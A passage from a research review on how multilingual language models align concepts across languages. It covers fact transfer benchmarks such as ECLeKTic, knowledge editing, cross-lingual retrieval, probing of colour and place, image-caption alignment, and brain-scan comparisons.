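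Researchers could take the hidden states for "savoir" and "connaître" from layers where the lens shows "know", and patch each into a prompt for translating another word into German. If the states contain only the English word, both should produce the same German verb. If "savoir" gives "wissen" and "connaître" gives "kennen", the model has kept a distinction that "know" doesn't make.

That result would still leave open whether the concepts lean toward English or only look that way through the lens. Comparing a model trained mostly on English with one trained mostly on Spanish could help settle this. Spanish has two verbs for "know", as German and French do. Both models would get the same amount of German and French. If the dominant language shapes the concepts, the English-heavy model should confuse the two verbs more often when it translates from German to French. If only the lens is responsible,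 it should show Spanish tokens instead of English ones for the Spanish-heavy model, but both models should confuse the verbs equally often. Because Spanish is closer to French than English is, the comparison would also need control words for which all four languages make the same distinctions. Harrasse and colleagues never made a language other than English dominant, so their models can't provide this comparison.

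## Why does knowledge still fail to pass between languages?

Llama 2 represents many simple concepts in much the same way across languages. Yet *Lost in Multilinguality* reports that it answered "多伦多" (Toronto) when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada. These findings are compatible because a fact is a link between concepts, in this case between Canada, capitals and Ottawa. A model could share all three concepts between languages but link them reliably only when the question is in English.

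### How large is the gap?

Comparing a model's accuracy in two languages doesn't show whether knowledge passes between them, because the model may have read the same fact in both. For *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. For example, only the German Wikipedia has an article on Tobias Meister, Brad Pitt's usual German voice actor. They turned such articles into 384 questions and translated each into the other 11 languages, with people checking the results. The transfer score is the share of facts a model gets right in the source language that it also gets right in another language.

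GPT-4o had the best transfer score in early 2025, at 67.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reached 77.0%, according to Google Research's *ECLeKTic* announcement. The most recent scores come from *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 model configurations in the first half of 2026.

| Model | Correct in source language | Correct in other languages | Transfer score | Adjusted score |
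|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5% | 60.5% | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 65.7% | 52.3% | 68.0 | 74.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8% | 44.1% | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5% | 45.2% | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8% | 25.4% | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 28.1% | 22.6% | 55.3 | 68.6 |

The last column corrects for a flaw in the transfer score. Suppose a model answers every question correctly half the time, whatever the language. It has no language gap, but its transfer score is only 50%, because it gives a wrong answer in another language to half the questions it answers correctly in the source language. Models are often inconsistent in this way even within one language. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, found that multilingual BERT and XLM-R often completed English paraphrases of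 the same fact differently, and were even less consistent in 45 other languages.

Bajpai and colleagues instead asked each question ten times in each language. If s_i is the share of correct answers to question i in the source language and t_i is the average share in the others, the adjusted score is the slope of the best line through zero:

m = Σ s_i t_i / Σ s_i²

The unreliable model in the example scores 1, or 100%, on this measure. Some apparent progress between models also disappears. The larger GPT-OSS model leads the 20-billion-parameter version by 7.5 points on the transfer score (61.0 against 53.5), but by only 2.1 points on the adjusted score (82.2 against 80.1).

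The remaining gap is mostly in factual knowledge. Among models whose training data run to January 2025 or later, the median adjusted score was 98% on school mathematics, 88% on academic multiple-choice questions and 75% on ECLeKTic. Older models had a median of 65% on ECLeKTic.

ECLeKTic probably overestimates transfer somewhat. Even if a language has no Wikipedia article on a subject, other websites in that language may mention it. Some answers are also easy to work out. One question is which country AFN Bremerhaven was in, and a model can answer it from the fact that Bremerhaven is a German city, without having been trained on any text about AFN.

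*Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can use their knowledge across languages by mixing languages within a question. The researchers took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and put the question and each of its four options separately into a language chosen at random from English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 68.6%, even though the models in the study translated well between these languages.

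However, missing knowledge explains only part of the drop. The 15 models did worst when only the correct option was in a foreign language, and they did better than on all-English questions when only a wrong option was in a foreign language. They evidently avoid options that aren't in English, regardless of content. Fine-tuning on mixed-language text narrowed the gap even when the text was unrelated to the questions, which also suggests that part of the difficulty was the unfamiliar format.

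Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned models on English text about Harry Potter and about 200 invented authors. The models answered questions about both subjects best in English, but they had also done best in English before the fine-tuning, so a general advantage in English could explain some of the gap.

### Does the model store a fact once, or once per language?

The clearest evidence that models store facts separately for each language comes from training them on invented facts. In Gaber and colleagues' small English–Arabic model, seeing a fact in one language barely helped the model answer questions about it in the other. With seven billion parameters, it helped more, but still only 5.9% as much as seeing the fact in the question's own language. The remaining gap would make sense if models learn to separate languages before they learn facts, as Blum and colleagues suggest.

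*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* reports a less extreme figure for real facts. Even with the facts' subjects removed from its Persian training text, a model chose the right answer in Persian for 39.9% of the facts it knew in English, compared with about 26% expected without any transfer.

A model can give the same answer in several languages without sharing the fact between them. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites earlier studies in which such models had often stored the fact twice.

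Knowledge editing can test whether a model stores a fact once for all languages. An edit changes a few of the model's weights so that, for example, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If the fact is stored once, the edit should change the model's answers in every language. According to *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), English edits to Llama 3.1 carried over to German but much less well to distant languages. The study also covers Hindi, Urdu and Chinese.

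It identifies the crowding of hidden states into a narrow region as a major cause. The formula behind ROME, one of the editing methods in the study, suggests how that could happen. ROME changes one weight matrix so that an input vector k, produced by the English prompt, leads to the new answer. Another input k′ receives the same change multiplied by

(kᵀ C⁻¹ k′) / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)

where C records how strongly typical inputs point in each direction. Dividing by C discounts the directions that all inputs share. In the earlier example of crowding, two translations had a cosine of 0.95 but a cosine of only 0.5 between their individual parts. With many dimensions, the translated prompt would get only about half of the edit. Two prompts can therefore look almost identical by raw cosine and still be too different for an edit to one to affect the other.

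This makes editing weaker evidence about how a model stores facts. When an edit in one language doesn't transfer to another, the model might have a second copy of the fact, or the edit might have been too narrow to reach a shared one.

### Questions that miss the fact

A model may have learned a fact in one language but fail to recall it when asked in another. If so, translating the question into a different language should help. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* with six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. They told each model to translate the question, answer it in the new language, and translate the answer back, without giving it any outside information. The table shows the gain in points over asking directly.

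| Instruction | ECLeKTic | Facts found in every language's Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Reason in the question's language | +6 | +7 |
| Go through English | +9 | +12 |
| Consider where the fact comes from, then choose a language | +15 | +16 |

Extra reasoning explains only part of the gain, since reasoning in the original language helped much less. English was also not the best intermediate language. The last column covers facts the model had presumably read in the question's own language, yet the model still answered better after going through another language. Evidently, a model can't always recall a fact in the language in which it learned it.

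Having the model consider the fact's origin worked slightly better on ECLeKTic than directing it straight to the source language, with 53.1% correct against 51.0%. Considering the origin may itself help the model recall related facts, so the choice of language might not explain all of the improvement.

Goldman and colleagues got similar results by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash hints. Its transfer score was 62.3% without hints, 70.0% when it was told the source language, and 75.8% when it was given the title of the original article in that language. The title shows how the name is written in the source language, which suggests that unfamiliar forms of names cause some of the failures. The model scored 96.0% when it was given the original article, so it rarely had trouble understanding the question or writing the answer.

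Recent models may take a similar detour without being told to. Turning off Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning lowered its adjusted score on ECLeKTic from 81.7 to 60.4. About 95% of its reasoning was in English, even for questions in their source language. But Bajpai and colleagues did not see the model translate whole questions before answering, so it isn't clear how the reasoning helps.

These results are more compatible with the storage experiments than they might seem. If a model recalls a fact when asked in German but not in Hindi, one can say either that it stored the fact "in German" or that it couldn't retrieve the fact from the Hindi question. Researchers could help distinguish these descriptions by patching the hidden states for "Tobias Meister" from the German question into the Hindi one. If the model then answered correctly in Hindi, the failure would lie in how it represents the Hindi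 name. Harrasse and colleagues' Arabic example, in which restoring missing features corrected an answer, is a small step toward such a test.

### Answers lost on the way out

Even if the model retrieves the fact, it still has to output it in the right language. In the Canadian example, the logit lens showed "Ottawa" in Llama 2's middle layers before the model wrote "Toronto" in Chinese.

*Lost in Multilinguality* looked for this pattern in 2,619 facts, comparing correct answers with cases where the model was right in English but wrong in another language. In both groups, the right answer rose towards the top of the lens's ranking in the middle layers. In the failures, a wrong answer then overtook it in the last few layers. The lens may exaggerate how English the middle layers are, but that matters less here because the competing answers are different cities, such as Ottawa and Toronto, rather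 than the same city named in two languages.

To test the explanation, the researchers replaced the last layers with a linear map for each language:

h_last ≈ W h_n + b

The map was fitted on facts the model already got right, using layer 30 for Llama 2 and layer 21 for the 560-million-parameter BLOOM. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. This supports the idea that the last layers cause some errors, since the map adds no facts about new subjects. But it removed only about 15% of the errors in each model. Some of the remaining errors may involve facts the models never learned. Both models are also old and fairly small, and errors caused by the last layers may be rarer in current models.

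### Broken words or separate tokens?

Tokenizers often split words in non-Latin scripts into many pieces, which could make names harder to recognise. Transfer is linked to script. On ECLeKTic, Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred facts easily among languages that use the Latin alphabet, including Indonesian, which is unrelated to the European languages in the test. The lowest score for any pair was 23.5%, from Portuguese to Japanese. Bajpai and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models, but only for facts.

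| Adjusted score, averaged over models | Same script | Different script |
|---|---|---|
| ECLeKTic | 79.1 | 61.7 |
| School mathematics | 89.6 | 89.1 |
| Academic multiple-choice questions | 79.0 | 80.9 |

A change of script probably hurts the transfer of facts because it changes how names are written. Languages with the same script usually spell a name like "Tobias Meister" the same way, so the model can use the name to retrieve the fact. In Hindi or Japanese, the name consists of different tokens. Words being broken into pieces is less likely to be the main problem, because a change of script should then also have hurt mathematics and the academic questions.

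Gaber and colleagues' experiment with two copies of English is also evidence against fragmentation as the cause. Words were split in the same places in both copies, but facts didn't pass between them. They then tried a more practical remedy for Arabic. They used a dictionary to replace each Arabic word with an English one, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar, and spelled out words missing from the dictionary in Latin letters. The table shows how much each appearance of a fact in one language helped the model learn it in the other.

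| How the model reads Arabic | Value of the other language |
|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.9% |
| Arabic words in Latin letters | −0.3% |
| English words from a shuffled dictionary | 3.0% |
| English words from the correct dictionary | 12.6% |

Sharing tokens helped only when the tokens had the same meaning. The dictionary version needed about 30% more tokens than ordinary Arabic, so its advantage didn't come from shorter text. With Russian, the same method raised the value from 1.9% to 23.3%.

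That still leaves most of the gap. The invented names of companies and people can't have been in the dictionary, so they presumably appeared spelled out letter by letter, in a form that may not match the English spelling. Handling names better might close more of the gap. Differences in grammar could also explain some of what remains.

### Buried in a shared index

Many systems search a collection of documents instead of relying on the model's memory. This makes missing facts less of a problem, but alignment still matters because the search usually compares a vector for the question with a vector for each document. *LAReQA* (2020) defined the task of finding the best answer in a pool of many languages, and argued that this task requires stronger alignment than earlier tests did.

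Suppose, for example, that a question is in Finnish and only an English page answers it. Suppose also that every vector has a topic part and a language part, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The cosine between two vectors is then the average of their topic similarity and their language similarity.

| Page | Topic similarity | Language similarity | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, answers the question | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
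| English, loosely related | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Finnish, loosely related | 0.3 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Finnish, nearly unrelated | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |

Searching only the English pages ranks the correct page first, and searching only the Finnish pages also gives a sensible order. But a combined search ranks both Finnish pages above the correct English one. Subtracting each language's average vector would fix this example, but real languages differ by more than a constant offset.

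*ChemCLIR-Bench* (2026) found this kind of gap in chemical patents. All eight embedding models retrieved evidence better within a language than across languages, and even the strongest missed much of the evidence in other languages. Re-ranking the results with a better model can't recover the missed evidence, because it only reorders documents that the first search found.

The training method affects how consistently a model ranks documents across languages. *MIMO* (2026) tested whether asking the same question in ten languages produced the same ranking. The rankings varied greatly with the language of the question when the model had trained only on questions and documents in the same language. The paper's own training method made them more consistent.

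### Which languages and words align worst?

Models generally do worse in languages with less training text. When Chua and colleagues extended their test to 16 languages, the gaps were especially clear for Finnish, Bengali and Amharic. Transfer also depends on direction. In Gemini 2.0 Pro, facts from Hindi sources passed to other languages 78.6% of the time on average, but facts from other languages reached Hindi only 59.6% of the time. Perhaps a Hindi name is easier to connect to its fact than a foreign name written in Hindi script. The asymmetry could also come from the questions, which differ between languages.

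Differences between kinds of words help explain the apparent contradiction at the start. Most experiments that found shared concepts used common nouns such as "book" and "lemon", which appear often in every language. ECLeKTic's questions are about local actors, companies and events, whose names may rarely appear in other languages. A model could align thousands of everyday words well and still have no useful representation of "Tobias Meister" in Hindi.

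Function words, which often have no single counterpart in other languages, also align poorly. Finnish, for example, uses an ending instead of a separate word for "in", so "in the house" is "talossa". But this probably does little harm to factual recall, which depends more on names and on the relation being asked about.

Idioms are harder because their meaning doesn't follow from their words. *Hubness, Not Anisotropy, Drives Cross-Lingual Retrieval Asymmetry in Multilingual Embedding Models* (2026) tested five commercial-grade encoders on 6,518 idioms and proverbs in English, Bangla, Hindi and Arabic. Sometimes an expression retrieved its translation, but the translation didn't retrieve the original. The paper attributes this to hubs, which are vectors that lie close to many others and which also disrupted the matching of word vectors. If a hub is even slightly closer to a proverb than the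 correct translation is, the search returns the hub.

### Can sharing do harm?

Sharing more knowledge between languages isn't always better, because some questions have different right answers in different places. Someone who asks in Finnish which number to call in an emergency probably needs 112, while someone who asks in English may need 911. A model that gave the American answer in Finnish would be consistent across languages but wrong. Tests that reward giving the same answer in every language could encourage this mistake, although ECLeKTic avoids this by naming the country in questions where it matters, as in "the Israeli adaptation of Survivor".

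There is some evidence that models do import answers. Zhong and colleagues saw wrong-culture answers in the middle layers, and Diskind and colleagues show a question that a model got wrong when reasoning in English but right when reasoning in Japanese. Neither study measured how often this happens, or whether closer alignment makes it more common. A shared error would also spread further, since a myth learned from English text could affect answers in every language.

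Gaber and colleagues found a different drawback. Replacing Arabic words with English ones improved the model's English predictions and its transfer of facts, but the model could no longer distinguish the two languages in its output. They solved this by giving the Arabic words separate tokens that share 90% of their embedding dimensions with the English ones. This reduced the value of the other language from 12.6% to 9.6%, a loss of about a quarter of the transfer.

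## Would images or other perception align languages better?

A photograph of a dog looks much the same whether its caption is in English or Finnish, so pictures might help a model match "dog" with "koira". How much they could add depends on how much a model can already learn about the physical world from text.

### Colour and place from text alone

Colour is a convenient test because psychologists have measured which colours look alike to people. CIELAB is a three-dimensional space where the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared CIELAB distances with the similarities between English colour words in BERT and two related models. They placed each word at the average position of the colours that 51 people had used it for, and kept the 18 most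 common words.

The two sets of similarities agreed only weakly. With the words in ordinary sentences, BERT's best layer scored 0.26 on Kendall's τ, which measures how far two tables rank the same pairs in the same order. This means that about 63% of the comparisons agreed, compared with 50% by chance. Shuffling the colours removed the agreement. Much simpler word vectors scored 0.23, so co-occurrence statistics probably carry most of this information.

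A second test gave more impressive results. A linear map from the word vectors predicted the colours of samples left out of the fit, and explained about 75 percentage points more of the variance than it did with scrambled colours. However, the left-out samples had the same names as samples used in the fit. A map that has learned where "red" belongs can place another red sample, so even arbitrary vectors for the 18 words might do well. That would explain why plain word counts scored almost as high.

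In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo tested newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, on colour descriptions in up to ten languages. In samples of 122 English descriptions, the CKA score between a text-only model and CIELAB peaked at 0.20 to 0.26, mostly in the first few layers, and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 in the last layer. Descriptions such as "bright red" matched perception three to four times better than descriptions without a basic colour term, such as "dull teal".

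The languages matched each other much better than they matched CIELAB. The average CKA score between languages was 0.60 to 0.71 at the input and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. Loyola and colleagues conclude that models learn a partly universal geometry of colour language, not of colour perception. The comparison slightly favours the match between languages, because two descriptions can share word pieces and CIELAB contains none. The score was highest at the input, before any layer had processed the words, which suggests that shared pieces contributed to the match.

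Models recover places more accurately. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of about 40,000 places through Llama 2 and fitted a linear map from its hidden states to latitude and longitude. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the map explained 91% of the variance in the positions of places it hadn't been fitted on, but only 36% within New York City.

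The model might represent only which country a place is in, with the map learning where each country lies. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the map. The error, measured as the share of other places that the map puts closer to the true location, rose from 0.07 to 0.16. Guessing would score 0.5. The map put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not the right position, which they consider weak evidence that the model has a spatial layout of its own. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) later applied a more flexible method to some of the same data and found curved arrangements of places and release dates in the smallest Llama 2.

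Still, places are an easy case for a text-trained model. People write that Turku is west of Helsinki, and encyclopedias print coordinates, but nobody can write down what red looks like.

Touch and movement seem harder to learn from text. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) discusses a study in which Xu and colleagues had four models rate about 4,000 words. The models' ratings matched people's best on properties such as pleasantness, less well on the senses, and least well on movement. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had trained on images, did better on vision-related properties than the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM. But these models also differ in size and training text, so the images may not be the reason. Some of the gap between models and people may also come from how models give ratings, since *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in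 which fine-tuning on some of the human ratings substantially improved the models' ratings.

### Matching photographs to words

Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, tested whether word vectors and image vectors form similar shapes. Their method was close to the one for matching two languages:

1. A vision model turns each photograph of, say, a royal palm into a vector, and the researchers average these vectors.
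2. A language model reads Wikipedia sentences that mention "royal palm", and the researchers average its hidden states for the phrase.
3. They fit a Procrustes rotation to 70% of the concepts.
4. For each remaining concept, they rotate the image vector and look for the nearest of 79,059 words and phrases.

With the best pair of models, the right word was among the nearest 100 for 64% of concepts, compared with less than 1% for the baselines. It was the nearest word for only about 5%. Larger language models did better. A list of 100 words is a lenient test, though, and it can include unrelated words with similar spellings. The list for the royal palm included "oil palm" and "coconut palm", but also "palazzo" and "palatinate".

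Some kinds of words matched much worse than others. The table shows how often the right word was among the nearest 100 for the same pair of models.

| Better-matched words | Score | Worse-matched words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One meaning | 57.2% | Four or more meanings | 25.4% |
| Outside the 100,000 most frequent | 64.0% | Among the 10,000 most frequent | 24.7% |
| Used in similar contexts | 67.6% | Used in varied contexts | 43.7% |
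| Photographs look alike | 70.5% | Photographs vary | 58.4% |

Rarer words usually align worse between languages. But common words match photographs badly, probably because they tend to have several meanings, which the averaging blurs together.

Li and colleagues go too far in arguing that any similarity between the vision and language models must come from the world because the models trained on independent data. Some of it could come from language, since people had sorted the photographs by noun, the researchers averaged them by noun, and the best vision model had learned to name categories of objects. A vision model that had only learned to fill in missing parts of photographs still scored about 55%, so the category training explains only part of the match. That test also used photographs sorted by noun, though, so the sorting may have contributed to the score.

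Li and colleagues also think their results undermine Bender and Koller's example of the unlabelled photographs, but they needed labelled pairs to find their rotation. A few hundred pairs were enough to beat chance easily. Without any pairs, the methods of Conneau, Artetxe, and Hoshen and Wolf all failed to find a correct rotation, although they could repair one that the researchers had partly spoiled. Text and images therefore seem alike enough to match with a few hundred labelled pairs, but Li and colleagues did not show that anyone could match them without labels.

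### Do physical words align worse than abstract ones?

If a lack of perception limits alignment, it should do so most for words that name things people see and touch. Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, collected 4,397 concepts with nouns in English, French, Romanian, Basque, Finnish, Japanese and Thai, and divided them into physical concepts, such as "vehicle", and abstract ones, such as "happiness". They prompted each model to summarise a concept in one word and used the model's last hidden state to represent it. They then used 3,000 concepts to fit a rotation from each other language's space into the English space, and checked whether each remaining concept landed nearest to its English counterpart.

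| Model | French, abstract | French, physical | Finnish, abstract | Finnish, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 63.5% | 50.1% | 21.0% | 18.6% |
| BLOOMZ | 64.9% | 52.5% | 10.7% | 6.4% |
| mT0 | 59.9% | 46.8% | 38.9% | 37.2% |
| Aya 101 | 58.5% | 44.6% | 40.8% | 30.8% |

Abstract concepts aligned better than concrete ones in all 24 combinations of model and language. These figures measure only how well the concepts can be aligned using a rotation, but Llama 2 matched 59% of the French concepts without one, so most of the French match did not depend on it.

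Peng and Søgaard attribute the result to word frequency, though it could also suggest that missing perception hurts alignment. The typical abstract word appeared about 12,800 times in the English Wikipedia and the typical physical word about 5,100 times. They didn't repeat the comparison with words of equal frequency, so their explanation is still a guess. They also mention an earlier study of word vectors that instead found that physical concepts matched better.

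Shared spelling might matter too. English and French spell many abstract words the same way, such as "nation" and "justice". The gap is 12 to 14 points in French but only 2 to 4 points in Finnish for three of the four models. However, those models matched far fewer Finnish concepts overall, which leaves less room for a gap.

Researchers could compare how well physical words such as "dog" and abstract words such as "justice" align, matching the two groups for frequency, spelling and number of meanings. If the physical words still aligned worse, that would suggest that perception supplies something the text lacks. If they aligned better, the likely reason would be that dogs vary less between Finland and England than ideas such as justice do, and the text already reflects this. Images might then add little. Finding no difference would be hard to interpret, because the two effects could cancel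 out.

Speakers of different languages often live in different physical surroundings. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* compared 53 languages and found that climate predicted some of the differences in how they organise meaning, beyond the effects of language and culture. Photographs of houses in Finland typically look different from those taken in Thailand, so adding pictures could even make a model represent some translations less similarly.

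### Pictures as a bridge between languages

The idea of translating through pictures predates today's language models. Li and colleagues trace it to a 2011 paper in which Bergsma and Van Durme built bilingual word lists from the visual similarity of labelled web images. If the pictures labelled "dog" look like the pictures labelled "koira", the two words are probably translations. The method should work best for words that name things people can photograph. In their 2018 paper *Limitations of Cross-Lingual Learning from Image Search*, Hartmann and Søgaard also collected images for verbs and adjectives.

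A newer approach applies contrastive training to the text model itself, moving each caption's vector towards the vector of its own picture and away from those of other pictures. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment Through Contrastive Image-Caption Tuning* (2025) reports that doing this with captions in several languages also aligned the languages with each other, without any translated text. The method worked even for languages missing from the text model's original training, and the aligned vectors could be used to retrieve translations.

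When an English and a Finnish caption describe the same picture, the geometry partly explains why this works. If each caption has a cosine of c with the picture, where c is positive, the cosine between the captions is at least

2c² − 1

Matching two captions to the same image guarantees that they are similar to each other only if both match the image closely. If each caption has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the image, their cosine similarity with each other must be at least 0.62. If each has 0.7, the minimum is about −0.02, so the captions need not be similar at all.

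A shared vision component doesn't make languages behave alike. In *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual*, de Curtò and Liz (2026) studied models that score how well a text matches each part of a picture. They used the same image encoder for 13 languages, so any differences had to come from the text side. In the larger model, a non-English word's highest score in a picture averaged 94% of the English word's, but the region the model picked out often differed. The test covered only 11 concepts, and it measured disagreement with English rather than mistakes.

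*Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026) suggests that timing is part of the problem, because a picture's meaning can emerge in the model too late to help at the stage when the languages are aligning.

### Is it the picture or the link?

In these experiments, a picture can show what a dog looks like, and it can also serve as an anchor between the languages, because an English caption and a Finnish caption of the same photograph are close to being translations. An arbitrary code number attached to both captions could also serve as an anchor, without showing what a dog looks like. The captions may even be direct translations, since *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) notes that multilingual models and benchmarks in this field derive from English ones.

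Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison that separates these effects. Loyola and colleagues' colour study comes closest. It includes PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model that Google built on the smallest Gemma 2. The table shows the CKA score between languages for descriptions of the same colours.

| Model | Input | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, text only | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
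| PaliGemma 2, text and images | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

The languages matched better in the middle of the vision-language model, as one would expect if pictures helped. But PaliGemma 2 also had extra training on captions, the study covers only colour, and there is only one such pair of models. CKA scores also can't show whether the languages are aligned.

A better experiment would train several copies of one model on the same English and Finnish text and the same captions, changing only what accompanies the captions.

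| Version | What accompanies the captions | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Only the text of the captions |
| B | Randomly chosen photographs | Practice with images, but no information about the words |
| C | The right photographs, none shared between languages | Perception without a direct link |
| D | The right photographs, shared between languages | Perception and a direct link |
| E | Code numbers, shared between languages | A direct link without perception |

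No two captions should be translations of each other unless they describe the same photograph, and versions D and E should use the same pairs. If perception itself helps, C should align the languages better than B, mainly for physical words. If D does no better than E, the shared photographs probably serve only as anchors. The researchers would need to measure cosine similarities without a rotation, compare them with a baseline of unrelated words, and train each version more than once.

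Leino and Tiedemann's results suggest that D might not be much better aligned than A for English and Finnish, because even real translations added little to the links already in the web text. Pictures could help more with a language that has little text and few links to any other.

### What brain scans add

People do perceive the world, so researchers can also look for shared meaning across languages in human brains. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) used brain scans of more than 100 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. They also ran each version of the story through a BERT model trained only on that language.

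They first compared the three models by fitting a rotation to half of about 1,650 matching sentences and testing it on the rest. The average correlation between languages, measured relative to untrained models, rose from 0.05 in the first layer to 0.15 in the later-middle layers. This correlation is modest, but it fits the loose match that Zhou and colleagues found between separately trained next-token models.

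They then fitted an encoding model for each listener, which is a linear map from a language model's vectors to brain activity. They predicted an English listener's brain activity from the English text of a part of the story left out of the fit, then compared the prediction with the activity of French and Chinese listeners at the same sentences. The predictions were only slightly less accurate than for other English listeners, and they worked in nearly the same brain regions. The differences were mainly in areas that process speech sounds.

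All three groups heard the same events in the same order, so some of the agreement might come from sentence length or exciting moments rather than detailed meaning. Zada and colleagues also point out that the text was a children's book, whose professional translators had tried to preserve its meaning.

A larger study, *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, 2025), partly avoids this problem. It includes two experiments with 20 multilingual models. In the first, encoding models fitted on speakers of 11 languages predicted the brain activity of speakers of a twelfth. In the second, encoding models predicted the brain activity of people listening to passages in nine further languages. Some of these encoding models had been fitted only on English speakers, including people who were reading unconnected sentences,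 so a shared storyline can't explain their success.

Predictions carried over best with language models that aligned translations most closely. Word length and word frequency didn't explain the result, and the researchers found no sign that similar grammar or sounds did. They conclude that the shared component is mostly meaning. Veerakone (2026) reports in *Many languages, one common neural code* that the full study appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in November 2026.

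A reviewer in *Open reviews* (2025) found the 2025 preprint's results compelling overall but had several concerns. The first experiment had only two or three participants per language, and the researchers excluded many whose responses didn't agree with each other. They also used English to locate each person's language areas, which might favour areas that respond similarly across languages. The journal version may have addressed some of these concerns.

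Comparing different people also adds noise unrelated to language. Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) avoids this by using brain scans of English–Chinese bilinguals reading stories in both languages. Their brains represented meaning largely the same way in each, with finer differences between the languages.

These studies are good evidence that speakers of different languages represent meaning in partly similar ways, and that language models capture some of what they share. They are much weaker evidence about grounding. Zada and colleagues' BERT models had never perceived anything, yet their vectors helped predict the brain activity of people who had. But the researchers used brain scans to fit the mapping between the vectors and brain activity, much as Gurnee and Tegmark used a real map to find representations of places in Llama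 2. Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, makes the related point that a match between a model and the brain isn't enough to identify the mechanism behind either.

The scans also can't show whether perception is why speakers of different languages respond alike, because neither study compared people with different sensory experience. A more informative study would compare sighted people with people blind from birth, in several languages. If sight helps align meanings across languages, responses to colour words should match less well between blind speakers of different languages than between sighted ones.
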